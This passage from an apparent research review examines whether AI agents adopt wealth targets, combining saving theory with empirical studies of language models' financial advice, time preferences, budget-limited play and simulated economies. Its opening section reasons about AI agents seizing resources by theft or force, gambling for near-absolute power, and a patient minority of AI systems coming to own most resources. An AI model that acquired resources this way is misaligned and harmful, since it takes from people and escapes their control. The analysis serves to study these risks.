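An AI system's target may be finite and still be worryingly large. In the shutdown example, it is 145 years' income. The target also grows with income, as it did for Carroll's savers. If operators increase a system's budget by 50 percent a year and its target is half a year's budget, it will hold about 58 times as much after ten years as at the start.

A target also limits only how much wealth an agent holds, not how it acquires it. In the saving models, wealth comes from income and returns, and nobody can take what belongs to someone else. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* predicts that AI systems will take resources from others "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent trades only as long as trade brings it more than force would. An agent with no savings and a target of five years' income might therefore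 steal that amount, even though it would want nothing more afterwards. If other agents can steal too, its own reserve is at risk, and it may spend part of its wealth on defence.

The models also assume diminishing marginal utility, which may not hold for an agent close to absolute power. Suppose 100 units would give an agent control over everything it cares about, while any smaller amount is worth little. With 50 units, the agent would accept an even bet between doubling its stock and losing it all, which the savers in the models would refuse. This agent might have a low target when it has no chance of gaining control, and abandon that target once it has a chance of reaching 100 units.

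Finally, competition can make a few unusual agents matter more than the typical one. In Becker's economy without risk, the most patient households end up with all the capital. Suppose 99 percent of AI systems, holding 99 percent of the resources, keep their stocks constant, while the other 1 percent increase theirs by 50 percent a year. That 1 percent would own half of all resources in about 11 years, as long as their returns did not fall. At 5 percent a year, it would take about 94 years. Thorstad may be right that the usefulness of resources alone does not show that most agents would pursue them to an extreme, but a small minority that did could still end up with most of them.

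## What AI systems do with budgets and savings

Researchers have begun to measure how AI systems handle money, mostly using large language models such as GPT and Claude. Some study the advice models give people. Others put a model in charge of simulated money, or work out what an agent with a known objective should do when its money can run out. Findings from one kind of study can't be assumed to hold for another. A model that recommends a six-month reserve to a household may not keep one itself, and an agent that hoards money in a game may be responding to the game's scoring rules.

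### Saving advice to people

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. For each year of a simulated life, they picked a prompt written by a participant of similar age, income and job status and inserted the simulated person's figures. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts.

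GPT-5.2 brought up liquidity in 84 percent of its answers, mostly by recommending an emergency fund, though only 6 percent of the respondents had mentioned it. Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, while more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that.

To infer how patient the advice was, Choukhmane and colleagues compared it with a model of lifetime saving in which people choose optimally. They looked for the values of β and γ that brought the model's savers closest to the people who followed the advice, both in their ratio of wealth to income while working and in their share of wealth held in stocks.

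| Source of the advice | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, respondents' prompts | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, respondents' prompts | 1.032 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, respondents' prompts | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt by the researchers | 0.990 | 4.7 |

With a steady return of 4 percent, the values in the first row give an absolute patience factor of about 1.014. A saver who lived forever could therefore have a wealth target only if their income grew by more than 1.4 percent a year. The simulated people all die by 90, so their wealth stays finite anyway.

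The estimate describes how much wealth people build up by following the advice, but it probably doesn't measure a stable preference. In the lifetime model, a patient saver with a large reserve draws on it after losing a job, so spending barely falls. People who followed GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by about half, roughly as much as their income fell. The advice also relied on rules of thumb. Multiples of 10 percent made up 31 percent of the recommended saving rates. More than 98 percent of withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4 percent of wealth, a limit that many financial advisers use, whereas almost nobody in the lifetime model withdraws so little.

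The researchers' own prompt gave GPT-5.2 complete information and asked it to plan over the whole life cycle. This reduced the rounding and the fall in spending after a job loss, and brought β below 1. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that the model may recommend too much saving to offset people's tendency to save less than they are told to.

One of the printed answers includes a savings target, an emergency fund of three to six months' essential expenses. That target is for a person who has rent to pay, and it is no evidence of how much a model would keep for its own purposes.

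### Money now or money later

A more direct way to measure patience is to offer a series of choices between a small payment soon and a larger one later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices. Psychologists usually summarise the answers with a number k, where a payment of A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. People's k is about 0.013, and the models' was between an eighth and a third of that. By this formula, $100 in a year's time is worth about $17 today to a typical person and between $39 and $63 to the models.

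The models therefore look more patient than people, but much less patient than the advice in the table implies. Part of the difference comes from the method, since these questionnaires also make people look far more impatient than their actual saving does.

The answers may not reflect a discount rate at all. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline of one to five years for receiving the money. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the payment that would come too late about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models nearly always chose correctly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not fit any orderly pattern of discounting, in which a larger premium makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes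 it less so.

Some answers may simply imitate people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports that when a user asked a model how it had made its choices, it replied that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate typical of humans. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but imitation would help explain why measured patience changes so much with the question.

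Prudence, the other requirement for a buffer-stock target, is even harder to find in these data. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports risk aversion in every model tested, but its estimates assume quadratic utility, which rules out prudence.

### An agent that stops when its budget runs out

With a known objective, there is no need to infer preferences from answers. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analysed an agent that plays a fixed number of rounds and maximises its expected total reward, without discounting or risk aversion. Each reward also changes its budget b:

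bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + max(−bₜ₋₁, rewardₜ)

If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and earns nothing more. It can therefore never lose more than it has.

The example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The last column of the table is for a budget of 10.

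| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

Without the cap, the moderate answer is best. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant prefers the extremely detailed answer, because it would lose only 10 of the possible 100. The user may have to bear the rest. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change the assistant's preference, since it would still lose only 10. Its designers could instead make asking, the safe action, the most attractive by adding a bonus of more than 8 for it.

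A long horizon instead favors caution. If 200 rounds remain and each is worth about 7, a 5 percent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of about 70. In the current round, the extremely detailed answer gains only 8 more than asking for detail. But it also leaves the assistant with a larger budget if it succeeds, so the horizon has to be quite long before the cautious choice is better. In the calculations, the assistant gives up the risky answer when the horizon is somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

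This agent becomes cautious even though its reward is linear, because it would lose all its later rewards if it ran out of money. The borrowing limit made the quadratic saver cautious in a similar way. The agent stops being cautious once it has enough money. With ten rounds left and a largest possible loss of 100 in any one round, a budget of 1,000 is always enough. The agent would still prefer 2,000, because it never spends its budget on anything else and a larger budget means a larger total reward, so 1,000 is not a wealth target.

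Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested several language models on a simple game. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the player runs out of money. With three rounds, the best play averages $6.88 after starting with gold and $6.50 after starting with silver. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time guarantees $11, while starting with gold and then switching to silver averages $10.

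Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one, as the theory predicts. When the prompt told them to answer quickly, they chose silver in the short game too, as did two models without extended reasoning.

The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical test. It shows more about how the models calculate than about their motives, because the prompt told each model to maximise its expected returns. The calculations were not always sound either. In its working for the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss in the last round, although a player with less than $10 could not lose that much.

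### Estimating what a task will cost

An agent can hold a sensible reserve only if it has some idea of what it will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could estimate their needs on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They recorded each model doing the task without a budget limit, then replayed the record. After every step, they asked the model to give a range for how much more it would use or to say that the task had become impossible. For most tasks the budget was tokens, the units of text that a model processes. For the warehouse it was money, weeks and storage space.

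On all four tasks, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Being good at a task did not make a model much better at predicting how much budget the task would need.

The estimates were still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still solvable from about 25 to 90 percent, but even after further training, its ranges contained the true cost less than half the time.

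An agent that relied on such estimates would tend to keep too little in reserve. The experiment did not test whether agents ration what they have, because the models made their predictions after the spending had happened.

### Running a company

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulation where their decisions affected the company's later finances. Each of eleven models acted as chief financial officer of a lending company for up to 132 months, starting with $15 million. Every month it could update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. New funds took one to six months to arrive, and the run ended with a score of zero if cash fell below zero. Two experienced finance professionals played the same game.

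| Finance chief | Runs that survived | Average peak cash | Months with no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | $181 million | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $100 million | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $54 million | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $52 million | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $39 million | 99% |

Only 16 percent of the models' runs survived. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when business conditions worsened. Peak cash partly reflects survival, since a company that lasts longer has more time to grow, but the experts had built up more than $150 million within the first 20 months, well before the downturn. GPT-5.4 explored in the first month and then did almost nothing until the money ran out. The large Qwen model kept making optimistic forecasts and put off raising funds until it was nearly too late.

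These failures look more like poor planning than a low target. A target would have been hard to see anyway, because every extra dollar of cash raised a surviving company's score by a dollar, however much cash it already had. The score was five times yearly revenue plus remaining cash, minus a charge for using tools.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test in which a model runs a vending machine, has the same limitation. It measures success by final net worth, so a model has no reason to stop accumulating. The models of the time had the opposite problem, and each one, on average, stopped selling before the end. In the *AutoVend* benchmark (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent manages 20 machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five agents did worse than a fixed inventory rule.

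Agents can also hold back too much. *SidConArena* (2026) uses a trading game that rewards early investment in productive assets. It describes agents that conserved resources and kept balanced inventories, which seemed reasonable each turn but left them with too little production later.

### Do agents hoard?

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) comes closest to testing for a wealth target. It simulates a Nepali town in which 100 language-model agents could work, buy food, run businesses and set prices. In nine runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. After 311 simulated hours, they still had 96.7 percent of the money. Regmi and colleagues contrast this marginal propensity to consume of about 3 percent with the 20 to 50 percent that economists usually find for people, and conclude that the agents are savers.

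The contrast is misleading because 311 hours is only 13 days, while the human figures generally cover months. If the agents kept spending at the same rate, about 21 percent of the money would be gone after three months and 61 percent after a year. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that they spent nothing extra. Slow spending is consistent with a target, since Carroll and Toche's saver with β = 0.96 would close only about 0.2 percent of the gap to its target in 13 days.

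The agents also had few ways to spend money other than on food. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the original model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b in runs without the grant, median wealth fell by 23 percent. Any tendency to hoard may therefore be specific to the original model and this town. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on wealth.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a shared renewable resource. The new study lets agents draw on a common energy store and measures a "reserve gap", meaning how far and for how long the store stays below the level at which it refills fastest. Even agents that would each keep a private reserve could empty a shared one, because an agent that leaves energy there cannot be sure of finding it later.
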